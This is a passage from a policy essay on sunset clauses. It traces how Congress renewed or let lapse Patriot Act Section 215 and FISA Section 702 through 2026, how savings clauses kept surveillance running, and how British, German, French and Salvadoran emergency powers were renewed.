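In late 2019 Congress extended the three provisions for three months in a stopgap spending bill. A few weeks later the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The errors concerned a different part of FISA, but they made renewing any part of it harder, particularly for Republicans.

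The House passed a renewal with some changes by 278 to 136 on 11 March 2020, four days before the deadline. The Senate preferred a short extension, which the House did not take up, and the provisions expired on 15 March. In May an amendment requiring a warrant for Americans' web browsing records fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. The Senate then passed an amended renewal by 80 to 16. When Trump threatened a veto and support from both parties weakened, House leaders withdrew the bill. Roll Call's *Explaining Section 215, FISA and reauthorization status as the 116th wraps up* (2020) attributes the failure to renew to disputes between the chambers.

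Both chambers had passed renewals by large majorities, but the two versions differed. Critics of sunset clauses fear this kind of accidental lapse. Yet Congress had years to correct it and did not, which suggests that enough members found the lapse tolerable.

The 2020 expiry was probably tolerable because the FBI kept some of its powers. Section 215 reverted to the version in force before the Patriot Act, which still let the FBI get records from the original four kinds of business, and the FBI could keep using the expired version in older investigations. The NSA had also already ended the most controversial use of the power, the phone records system created by the 2015 Act, after technical problems led it to delete a large amount of data.

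### Section 702 from 2012 to 2018

The first renewal of Section 702 resembled the Patriot Act extension of 2011. The House passed the bill in September 2012 by 301 to 118, but the Senate waited until 28 December, three days before the power would expire. The Senate rejected every amendment, including one by Wyden to make the government report whether it had estimated how many Americans' communications it was collecting. It then passed the bill by 73 to 23, about five months before the Snowden leaks began, extending the power for five years without changing it.

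The next deadline, at the end of 2017, was the first for Section 702 since those leaks, which had also revealed much about how the government used it. Congress extended the deadline to 19 January 2018 with another stopgap in a spending bill. The House rejected a proposal with a broad warrant requirement by 233 to 183, then passed a renewal by 256 to 164. The Senate passed it by 65 to 34, and the president signed it on the last day.

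This renewal lasted almost six years. In some criminal investigations unrelated to national security, the FBI would now need a court order to read Americans' messages found through a search, though it could still run the search without one. The debate was much better informed than in 2012 because the public knew more, but critics won far less than they had over phone records in 2015. No court had ruled against Section 702 as one had against bulk collection, which strengthened the position of members of Congress who wanted to keep it.

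### The 2024 act

Section 702 was due to expire again on 31 December 2023. That May, the government published a surveillance court opinion describing improper searches by the FBI. The Daily Signal's *HOUSE DIVIDED* gives the total as more than 278,000. Congress could not agree on a reform bill by December, so it used the annual defence bill to extend Section 702 temporarily, to 19 April 2024.

In April, House leaders brought to the floor the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which would have renewed the power for five years. Nineteen Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat the procedural motion needed to begin debate. Speaker Mike Johnson then cut the renewal to two years, partly so that a new president could revisit it, and promised critics a separate vote on a bill to stop agencies buying Americans' personal data.

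On 12 April the House voted on an amendment to require a warrant before officials searched the database for an American's messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and certain cyberattack investigations. Its sponsors ranged from Jim Jordan, a conservative Republican, to Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat. The White House objected that the rule would keep officials from reviewing critical information they had lawfully collected, according to a statement quoted in Communications Daily's *House Approves FISA Extension as Warrant Provision Narrowly Fails* (2024).

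The amendment failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Speakers often do not vote, but Johnson voted against it. One member's vote could have changed the renewal's most important term, so it is hard to call the renewal routine.

The House passed the bill by 273 to 147, with both parties divided. The Senate received it less than a week before the deadline and voted on the last day. According to the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), senators agreed to consider six amendments and to require 60 votes for passage. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House after the deadline, and all six failed. Shortly after midnight, the Senate passed the bill by 60 to 34.

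The Act requires a supervisor or attorney to approve FBI searches for Americans. It also requires penalties for staff who search improperly and gives Congress and the Justice Department's inspector general more oversight (Kuersten, 2025, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*). An amendment that the House adopted by 269 to 153 made the FBI report the number of searches for Americans to Congress every quarter.

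The Act also enlarged the power by widening the definition of a communications provider. The change came from an amendment by Michael Turner, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, which passed by 236 to 186. The government could now compel help from other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Homes, hotels, restaurants and some other places were exempt. The surveillance court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre, fell outside the old definition, and supporters said the amendment closed that gap. Demand Progress' *Lieu, Neguse, Other Dems Tank Tie Vote on Key Privacy Protection* (2024) called the change dangerous and overly broad because it could cover many ordinary businesses. The Justice Department said it would apply the definition narrowly, but the definition did not include that limit.

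Two other amendments also passed, letting the government use the power more widely to vet foreigners travelling to the United States and to investigate drug trafficking. Supporters of surveillance had used the deadline as effectively as its critics had. When a bill must pass by a set date, legislators can attach any measure that has majority support, including one that expands the power being renewed.

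### Whether deadlines or disclosures won the reforms

Defenders of sunset clauses argue that the deadlines made agencies bargain over reform bills they could otherwise have ignored, because the agencies stood to lose the whole power. Sceptics reply that the deadlines accomplished little until Congress learned from leaks, inspectors and courts what it was renewing. The dates allow a rough test of the two views.

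| Main deadline | Disclosure before the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Warrantless wiretapping (2005) | Tighter terms, and 14 provisions made permanent |
| February 2010 | None about phone records | One year, unchanged |
| May 2011 | None about phone records | Four years, unchanged |
| December 2012 | None of comparable importance | Five years, unchanged |
| June 2015 | Bulk phone records (2013), court ruling (2015) | One-day lapse, then an end to bulk collection |
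| January 2018 | Leaked documents on Section 702 (2013) | Six years, with a narrow new limit |
| March 2020 | Errors in wiretap applications (2019) | Lapse |
| April 2024 | Improper FBI searches (2023) | Two years, with new limits and wider reach |

The table supports the sceptics at first. Congress renewed the powers unchanged at all three deadlines that did not follow a major disclosure, while something changed at all five that did. The 2010 and 2011 renewals are especially strong evidence, because reformers had bills ready but could not get their terms adopted. With only eight cases, other explanations are possible, such as fading memories of the 2001 attacks and Republicans' growing suspicion of the FBI after 2016. But it is hard to name a reform that a deadline produced while Congress was uninformed.

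For almost two years after the Snowden leaks, Congress had nearly all the important information about the phone records programme but passed no law to end it, which shows that disclosure alone was not enough. A reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate in November 2014, more than six months before the power was due to expire. It won 57 on 23 May 2015, after the appeals court had ruled, and 67 ten days later, after the power had lapsed. Members had learned little in those ten days, so the best explanation for the additional votes is that the plain renewal McConnell wanted had failed, leaving members to choose between the reform and no power at all.

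The deadline also deprived McConnell of the advantage that leaders usually gain from delay. The tariff emergencies continued in 2025 when House leaders delayed the resolutions to end them, but Section 215 expired while McConnell held out for renewing it unchanged. If the section had been permanent, he could have declined to schedule the reform bill, and the programme would have continued until a court stopped it.

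A court might well have ended bulk collection, since the appeals judges had already found the programme unlawful, and sceptics can fairly argue that it would have ended within a year or two in any case. But the ruling bound only the courts in three states, and the government could have appealed. In the 2015 Act, Congress also designed a replacement system and required the publication of later surveillance court opinions, which a judge could not have done.

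The two explanations are harder to separate for 2024. The FBI had already tightened its own search rules in 2021 and 2022, after the surveillance court criticized it, and the 2024 Act wrote several of those rules into law. That supports the sceptics. But Lauenroth credits the deadline with making the government release far more information than before, and the publication duty in the 2015 Act helped make the court's criticism public. An expiry date can therefore draw out some information if someone outside the agencies already knows enough to ask for it. In 2011 the few senators who knew had to keep what they knew secret, and the government could get a four-year extension without telling anyone else.

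## The 2026 lapse of Section 702 and what survives expiry

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on how to renew it. Congress had missed a deadline for this power once before, in April 2024, but by less than a day. This time, Congress had still not restored the power by early December. The intelligence agencies continued collecting foreigners' messages because a savings clause keeps existing court approvals in force until they run out. The current approval lasts until March 2027.

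### From February to June

The 2024 act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. The Trump administration was slow to say whether it wanted a renewal. Perez and Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Classified hearing erupted in frustration* that officials from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies would not say at a classified Senate hearing in early February, even when Republican senators pressed them. Trump had written "KILL FISA" on social media in 2024, but in March 2026 he called for an 18-month extension with no changes, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026).

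In the early hours of 17 April, Speaker Mike Johnson tried to pass a five-year renewal of Section 702 with some new limits on FBI searches, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. He then tried an 18-month extension, which failed when about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in voting against it. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House passed a ten-day stopgap, and the Senate agreed by voice vote that morning. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that House leaders had prevented another vote on requiring a warrant for searches about Americans, a proposal that had failed on a tie two years earlier.

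On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Under the bill, FBI staff would need an attorney's approval, but not a warrant, for searches about Americans, and would have to justify each search in writing. Anyone who misused the system could face up to five years in prison. According to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026), Johnson had also added a ban on any future central bank digital currency to win over members of his own party. Senate Republican leader John Thune had repeatedly called the ban unacceptable.

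The next day Congress passed a second stopgap, which moved the deadline to 12 June. Senator Ron Wyden had wanted a shorter extension. As a concession to him, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the executive branch to declassify a surveillance court opinion from March within 15 days, The Intercept (2026) reported.

On 5 June the Senate refused to take up the House bill. On 10 June Wyden offered two more deals: a nine-month renewal with a warrant requirement, or a five-week renewal with more transparency. Each needed unanimous consent, and Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, objected to both, according to Demand Progress' *Senate Surveillance Hawks Shoot Down Deal to Renew FISA* (2026). The House rejected a final extension of about three weeks on 11 June and left for recess. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA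 surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) and Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) break down the two June votes by party.

| Vote in 2026 | For | Against | Democrats for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, three-year renewal, 29 April | 235 | 191 | 42 | 22 |
| Senate, taking up the House bill, 5 June | 47 | 52 | 1 | 7 |
| House, short extension, 11 June | 198 | 218 | 7 | 19 |

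### Warrants, Pulte and the election bill

The oldest dispute behind the lapse was about warrants. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January that the government should not need a second approval to look at information it had already collected lawfully. Critics reply that the first approval was given without considering the American whose messages the FBI wants to read. Senator Mike Lee, who summed up his position as "No warrant to protect Americans? No FISA", was one of the seven Republicans who voted no on 5 June.

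Both sides could find support in the FBI's figures. Its searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court opinion from March would have been more useful, but most members of Congress and the public could not read it. In a letter to colleagues that April, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had found "major compliance problems".

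The warrant dispute explains why Congress could not pass a long renewal, but not why the stopgaps ran out, since Congress had passed two in April with the dispute unresolved. By June, Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had sent the Justice Department criminal referrals accusing four of the president's political opponents of mortgage fraud. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 did not want him to have access to a database that officials can search for Americans' messages. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Warner voted against the renewal in the Senate, and Trump responded to the criticism by moving up Pulte's start date, The Intercept (2026) reported.

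The votes fit this explanation. Between April and June, Republican opposition in the House fell only from 22 to 19, while Democratic support fell from 42 to seven. If 42 Democrats had voted for the June extension, it would have won by 233 to 183. Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte* reports that Johnson was seeking a two-thirds majority, or 278 of the 416 votes cast, so the extension might still have failed. But a three-week bill would probably have attracted more Democrats than a three-year one.

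There is a case for linking Pulte's appointment to the renewal of Section 702, although Republicans argued that it had nothing to do with surveillance law. A legislature that lends out a power for a limited time can reasonably ask who will hold it. Under a permanent law, Democrats could only have complained about the appointment. Their refusal to support renewal may even have worked, since Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor in New York, as permanent director a few hours after the House vote, but members had left town by then. Common Dreams quotes a congressional reporter who thought that announcing the nomination the night before, or even that morning, could have helped avoid the lapse.

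The third dispute came from the president. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats believed they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused Clayton's nomination in the week after the lapse. Trump also said he would not sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to the SAVE Act, a bill requiring voters in federal elections to prove their citizenship and show photo identification (Fox News, *Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns*, 2026). This demand helps explain why the lapse continued, but it cannot have done much to cause the lapse, because Congress had not passed a renewal for him to sign.

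### Why collection continued

Section 702 works through yearly approvals. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle what they collect and search it. The surveillance court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to one year. The government then sends directives that require communications companies to help. Once the court has approved a certification, none of this requires another vote in Congress until the year is over.

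The court gave its latest approval in March 2026, about a month before Section 702 was first due to expire. The order is secret, but lawmakers and congressional aides have described it. The Brennan Center calculates that the order runs until 17 March 2027.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the savings clause, which Congress wrote into the 2008 law and has since amended. Under this clause, any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued by the surveillance court or the government stays in effect until it expires. Section 702's rules and the court's supervision continue to apply. Because the court approves procedures rather than individual targets, the agencies can presumably keep watching existing targets and add new ones.

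Before the lapse, several members of Congress doubted that the companies would keep cooperating. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, thought they would lose their protection against customer lawsuits. The text of the clause suggests otherwise, since it says this protection "shall continue to apply to any directive". Companies can still challenge directives before the surveillance court, and the government can still ask it to enforce them. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) puts the fine for refusing at $250,000 a day and quotes Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who said the court has 30 days to settle a challenge.

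Himes warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. That was true of the current clause, but the surveillance court had ruled on a very similar one in 2008. That clause was part of the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that expired in February 2008. Yahoo was then refusing to obey directives issued under the act, and the government had asked the court to compel the company. The clause kept directives in force "until their expiration". The surveillance court concluded that the directives still bound Yahoo and that it still had the authority to enforce them. An appeals court upheld the result without addressing that authority, which leaves companies limited room to challenge it again.

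Some powers ended on 12 June. The expiry date applied to all of Title VII of FISA, which also contains rules for targeting Americans abroad (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026). The older parts of FISA have no expiry date, so the government can still get a court order against an individual target if it shows probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

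Once the certification runs out, the agencies would generally have to rely on this older procedure. They had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. Obtaining a separate order for each would mean about 960 applications a day for a year, and many targets would not meet the stricter standard, so the agencies would presumably have to drop most of them. In practice, Congress was deciding in June 2026 whether to let this major surveillance programme run for nine more months without a statute behind it, although on paper the programme was due to end that month.

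### The warnings and the November testimony

Supporters of renewal had given drastic warnings about a lapse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would be "devastating to our national security". Cotton told the Senate that even a few weeks without the power could be fatal. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was more careful. He hoped the existing certification would still apply, but he expected serious litigation and saw "a very real possibility" that collection would stop for a time, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

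Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Shutt he was fairly confident that there would be "no immediate consequences". Glenn Gerstell, another former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR, in the report WBAA carried, that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could have removed it with a short extension.

In November Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to a 20 November report by The Intercept that Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* summarizes. He added that Congress still needed to renew the law soon so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

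This testimony is good evidence against the most drastic warnings, because Clayton wanted a renewal and had good reason to mention a large loss if there had been one. Still, a few valuable sources could be lost while the total stays steady, and there may have been a decline that wasn't "substantial". The surveillance court also works in secret, so the public might not learn for some time that a company had challenged a directive. But nothing in the testimony suggests that the programme stopped or nearly stopped.

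The same month, Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to congressional leaders that any delay would risk the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. The letter is easier to reconcile with the testimony if the danger lies in March 2027, when the certification runs out, rather than in the months since June. Officials also often mention that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. That figure is a reason to care about what happens in March, but it is weak evidence that the lapse itself has done harm, because collection continued.

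### After the deadline

Congress lost interest after the feared deadline passed without visible damage. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July legislators seemed in no rush to restore the power before their August recess. Warner's statements show the change. Before the deadline, he said "We couldn't go without 702 for that six months", as quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). Afterward, he argued that "there has not been a lapse", according to Fox News' *Dems unite on anti-terror spying authority amid standoff over Trump's DNI pick*.

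The government also had less reason to explain itself. The March opinion that Cotton and Warner had asked to have published within 15 days was still secret in late June. The law required the government to declassify it by mid-September, and Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it missed that deadline too. WIRED, which Banner and Backbone cites, reported that the court had objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires. If that is right, the opinion bears directly on whether the 2024 limits work, and members of Congress may have to vote on the next renewal without seeing it.

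The midterm elections in November revived the subject. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, which will take over in January 2027. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, then proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill before the old Congress ended. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, as saying that a renewal in early 2027 would be "a very different 702". He was advising Republicans to act before his own party gained the power to change the terms.

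A coalition of 27 groups replied on 12 November with a letter urging congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported. The groups objected on grounds of procedure as well as privacy. When negotiators from the two chambers add a renewal to the final text of the defence bill, a member who wants a warrant requirement has no amendment to vote for and can only vote against the whole bill. Congress had extended Section 702 through the defence bill in December 2023, but only as a four-month stopgap.

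Supporters answered that time was short. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a commentary by the pseudonymous Locke Step, reports that the three officials wanted Congress to act by 9 December and that Rounds said there weren't two weeks to spare for a separate bill. Cornyn argued that waiting for the new Congress could leave too little time to get new court orders before the current ones end. Goitein disputed this, saying that once the government applies for new certifications, the existing ones continue until the court rules. If she is right, a renewal passed shortly before 17 March would be early enough, and the hurry had more to do with which Congress would write the terms.

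As of early December, no decision on Section 702 had been reported. Neither chamber's version of the defence bill had included it as of late October. Warner thought the renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, while Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted that it could pass at all that year. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed putting it in the defence bill. On 2 December the two chambers were still negotiating, and leaders were considering merging the defence bill with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to Sledge (2026), *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

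### Old investigations and export controls

The Patriot Act's savings clause was narrower than the one for Section 702. When Section 215 and two related provisions lapsed in 2015 and again in 2020, the FBI could go on using them only for investigations that had begun, or offences that had been committed, before the expiry date. But the clause had no end date, and an investigation of a large terrorist group can stay open for many years. The FBI may therefore still be able to investigate some old targets with a power that Congress let lapse in March 2020.

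A power can also survive without a savings clause if its holder can exercise it under another law. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government control exports of goods and technology with military uses. It lapsed several times, and presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring national emergencies and using IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law. George W. Bush declared the latest of these emergencies on 17 August 2001, three days before the act expired. He cited the threat of unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology, which existed only because Congress was about to let the act lapse.

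Presidents have renewed that emergency every year since. Companies needed to know which exports required a licence, and a sudden end to the controls could have let sensitive technology leave the country for good. The emergency prevented both problems, but it also let Congress put off a decision, and Congress did not pass a permanent law on export controls until 2018. The emergency continued even after that, partly because the new law kept a few provisions of the old act, on sanctions for spreading weapons, which still depend on IEEPA.

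On 6 June 2026, a day after the Senate refused to take up the renewal of Section 702, Senators Cotton and Grassley wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and find other ways to watch them. If necessary, the agencies were also to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance "to remedy the gap left by the lapse". The contingency plan was prudent, since nobody could be sure that the companies would cooperate. It also meant that the chairmen of two committees responsible for the law were asking the executive branch to prepare a way around the legislature's refusal to renew it.

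Such an order would have had a weaker legal basis than the export emergencies, which rested on a statute, IEEPA. FISA, by contrast, makes it a crime for officials to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes. The March certification was still in force, so there was no immediate need for an executive order, but the question could return in 2027.

### When a savings clause removes the pressure to decide

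These arrangements differ in how much of the power survives, how long it lasts, and whether its holder can use it for new purposes. The bankruptcy statute of 1800 is among the more cautious.

| Expired law | What continued | Until when | New uses allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy Act of 1800 | Cases already under way | The end of each case | No |
| Patriot Act provisions (2020) | Older investigations and offences | The end of each investigation | Only within old cases |
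| Section 702 (2026) | Nearly the whole programme | 17 March 2027 | Yes, presumably including new targets |
| Export Administration Act (2001) | The export rules, under another law | No fixed date | Yes |

A savings clause does the most good when it protects people who relied on the law and had no say in whether it lapsed. A creditor halfway through a bankruptcy case in 1803 would have lost money if the proceedings had stopped. A phone company that obeyed a directive in May 2026 should not face a lawsuit because Congress missed a deadline in June. A savings clause also limits the damage from accidental lapses. When Congress is only a day late, as in 2015, it makes little sense for the agencies to shut down a large surveillance system and restart it the next morning.

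An accidental lapse needs only a few days or perhaps weeks of cover, but the savings clause for Section 702 provided nine months. The 2024 act was supposed to last 24 months, and with the stopgaps and the savings clause the agencies will have had almost 35. The extra time also depended on when the court acted. If it had given its approval in June 2025 instead of March 2026, the same clause would have kept collection going for only days after the lapse. The government decides when to submit a certification, so it has some influence over how much expiry disrupts collection.

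When Section 215 expired in 2015, the surveillance court's last order for the bulk phone records programme expired with it, so the NSA had to stop collecting, and the Senate passed the reform bill the next day. In 2026 neither side had to compromise, because both expected collection to continue after the lapse. Supporters of Section 702 could reject Wyden's nine-month renewal with a warrant requirement, and Democrats could hold out over Pulte. The savings clause was only one cause of the delay, since Trump's demand for the election bill would have been an obstacle anyway. But members of both parties cited the March certification to explain why the lapse was tolerable.

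The savings clause only postponed the decision. The certification has a fixed end date, and the push to use the defence bill began four months before it. The export emergency had no fixed end because each president could renew it alone, and Congress took 17 years to replace the statute. A fixed-term savings clause therefore protects a legislature from the consequences of its own indecision much less than a substitute power that the holder can renew.

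Congress could have made the loss more gradual by letting the agencies keep their existing targets but add no new ones. The programme would have become less useful every week, giving both sides a growing reason to settle. The drawback is that a new threat may well come from somebody who was not yet a target when the law expired.

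## Emergency powers that parliaments renew every few weeks or months

Congress usually had years between its votes on surveillance powers, and US presidents can renew a national emergency without any vote. Several parliaments have voted more often on emergency powers, which lapsed after a few weeks or months unless a majority voted to continue them. These frequent votes did not reliably bring closer scrutiny. Of the five cases below, El Salvador has the shortest interval between votes and the least debate.

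| Emergency powers | Time between votes | Renewals | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Prevention of Terrorism Acts (1974) | Six months, later a year | About 24, plus three new Acts | Mostly moved into a permanent Act in 2000 |
| UK, Coronavirus Act (2020) | Six months | Three | Mostly expired in March 2022 |
| France, state of emergency (2015) | Two to seven months | Six | Ended in November 2017, after some powers moved into ordinary law |
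| Germany, epidemic situation (2020) | Three months from 2021 | Four | Lapsed in November 2021, with narrower replacement rules |
| El Salvador, state of exception (2022) | 30 days | 57 by late November 2026 | Still in force |

### The Prevention of Terrorism Acts

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people and injured nearly 200. Within days, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved an order to continue it. The Act banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and let police hold terrorist suspects for 48 hours, or for up to seven days with the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Secretary could also exclude suspects from Great Britain without a trial.

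At the first renewal, in May 1975, Home Secretary Roy Jenkins said he had "no intention of letting the renewal of these powers become a habit". Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that MPs debated the order from 7 pm to 10 pm (*Prevention of Terrorism*, 1975) and returned to it later that night (*Commons Sitting of 19 May 1975*, 1975). Jenkins reported that he had made 51 exclusion orders and extended 91 detentions. When an MP asked whether he had ever refused a police request for an extension, he said he did not believe so.

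MPs could accept or reject the order but not amend it. Jenkins therefore promised that if he still needed most of the powers in November, he would bring in a new bill, which they could amend. Hansard (1975) records that he announced one in October and that Parliament then extended the old Act for only four months while it considered the bill. The short deadline had led Parliament to reconsider the law in full, but the resulting 1976 Act needed renewal only once a year.

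By 1982 MPs were debating renewal late at night. That year's debate began at 11.07 pm, and MPs approved the order by 138 to 53 at about 12.35 am, according to Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism* (1982). Home Secretary William Whitelaw said he sought renewal "in no routine spirit", and he gave MPs far more information than a US continuation notice contains. He told them, for example, that police in Great Britain had detained 257 people under the Act in the past year, the fewest since 1974. He also announced a review of the Act by Lord Jellicoe. But the review's terms of reference took "the continued need for legislation against terrorism" as given, and Whitelaw said the review should not focus on whether Britain needed the Act.

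Roy Hattersley, Labour's spokesman, had voted for the 1974 Act after six of his constituents died in the Birmingham bombings. He now complained that MPs were voting "virtually blindfolded", because the Home Secretary could not publish the intelligence behind his decisions.

A new Act in 1984 required yearly renewal and was due to expire after five years. As that date approached, Lord Colville, who had independently reviewed the Act, recommended making its core powers permanent. Home Secretary Douglas Hurd agreed that the threat would last, but wanted Parliament to keep deciding each year. In February 1988 he announced that the next Act would have no final expiry date and that Parliament would renew its powers yearly, "in whole or in part". MPs had 90 minutes to discuss both this plan and the renewal for the coming year, and they approved the renewal by 261 to 162, according to Hansard's *Prevention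 of Terrorism* (1988).

The yearly vote also became a test of how tough each party was on terrorism. Hurd told Labour that it could not claim to be returning to responsibility if it voted against the order. In 1991 the Commons renewed the powers by 303 to 138 after the Home Secretary rejected Labour's offer of all-party talks, according to Statewatch's *PTA debate [1991] (1)* (1991), a civil liberties group's bulletin. The Home Secretary opened his speech the next year by mocking Labour's embarrassment over how to vote (Hansard, 1992). An MP with doubts about one of the powers has little reason to raise them in such a debate, because opponents will call it weakness on terrorism.

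Ministers asked for renewal whether or not the bombing had stopped. In May 1975, during an IRA ceasefire, Jenkins argued that Parliament would look foolish if it let the Act lapse and the ceasefire then failed. In 1982 Whitelaw pointed to recent bombs in London. In 1994 Michael Howard said that an end to the powers had long been "a hope rather than an expectation" (Hansard, 1994). In March 1995, six months into a new ceasefire, he asked for another year (Hansard, 1995).

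Phillip Whitehead, a Labour MP, had predicted in 1975 that if terrorism did not return, people would say the Act was succeeding. Howard's caution had some basis, because the IRA ended its ceasefire with a large bomb in London in February 1996. Still, if violence and the absence of violence are both reasons to renew, it is hard to say what could show that the powers should end.

Parliament eventually dropped the exclusion power. In 1998, a year after Labour returned to government, ministers left it out of the renewal order, which was easy because partial renewal was allowed. The Terrorism Act 2000 then gathered the remaining laws into a single permanent code. Only one part of the code, on Northern Ireland, needed renewal, according to the House of Commons Library's *Reviewing counter-terrorism legislation* (2010).

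From 2005, British ministers could use control orders, a new temporary power against terrorism, to restrict suspects' movements without a trial. Parliament renewed this power every year until 2011. Only 13 MPs attended the first renewal debate, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018). The replacement law needed renewal only every five years. Blackbourn (2016), in *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws*, quotes an MP who asked whether the five-yearly review would be more thorough than the "annual on-the-nod review". The minister expected "a considered review". The longer interval did not make the review any more careful, and the committee debate lasted 32 minutes.

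### The six-month votes on the Coronavirus Act

MPs first voted on the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions on 30 September 2020 and renewed them by 330 to 24. The Herald reported that more than 300 MPs did not vote. Several were angry at the 90-minute limit on debate, which the Conservative Charles Walker called an "utter, utter disgrace".

The motion printed in Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Act 2020 (Review of Temporary Provisions) Debate* (2020) covered every temporary provision at once, so an MP could not vote to keep the measures for recruiting health workers but drop the detention power. A Commons committee's report, UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government’s handling of Covid-19*, had treated health provision, detention and elections as separate matters for MPs to consider.

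The motion also mattered less than it seemed, because rejecting it would have left England's main lockdown rules in force. Ministers made those rules under a 1984 public health law that had no expiry date, although City A.M.'s *MPs vote to extend emergency coronavirus powers for another six months* (2021) described the Coronavirus Act as the source of their power to impose lockdowns.

Even so, the first deadline had some effect. Dozens of Conservative MPs wanted to amend the renewal motion to guarantee Parliament a vote on new national restrictions before they took effect, although those restrictions were made under a different law. The Speaker did not allow an amendment, but ministers promised such votes wherever possible.

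The second debate, in March 2021, lasted three and a half hours, and MPs renewed the provisions by 484 to 76, according to Herald.Wales' *MPs vote to extend emergency coronavirus powers*. They renewed them again that October without a recorded vote. None of the six-monthly votes came close to ending the Act. Most of the remaining provisions instead expired in March 2022, when the Act reached its two-year limit and ministers chose not to use their power to postpone the date.

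### Molloy's case for better reviews

When Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, the legal scholar Sean Molloy warned against relying on its expiry date. In *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, he pointed to the poor attendance and short debates at earlier renewals of anti-terrorism laws. In *Approach with Caution* (2021), he argues that without effective review, a sunset clause can make it easier for a government to obtain emergency powers and still fail to stop them from becoming normal.

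The British record supports Molloy's doubts about weak reviews. The evidence is weaker for his suggestion that six months might be too long to wait for a review. It is also unclear who should carry out the reviews. Molloy notes that reviews by politicians may become partisan, and that reviews by an independent expert raise doubts about how democratic the process is.

In the 1980s Britain appointed independent experts to review the powers, and their reports gave MPs better information. Colville also recommended abolishing the power of exclusion, but Hurd rejected this and Parliament kept renewing the power for ten more years. Effective review seems to require both a good report and a legislature that is willing and able to act on it.

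In 2007, Canada's government asked parliament to extend the investigative powers in the 2001 Anti-Terrorism Act for three more years. The opposition parties defeated the motion on 27 February, and the powers expired on 1 March, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020), an essay by Molloy. The Liberals, who had created the powers while in office, voted against keeping them. The opposition was able to defeat the motion because the Conservative government lacked a majority. Parliament enacted similar powers in 2013, but this required a new law.

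### France's two-year state of emergency

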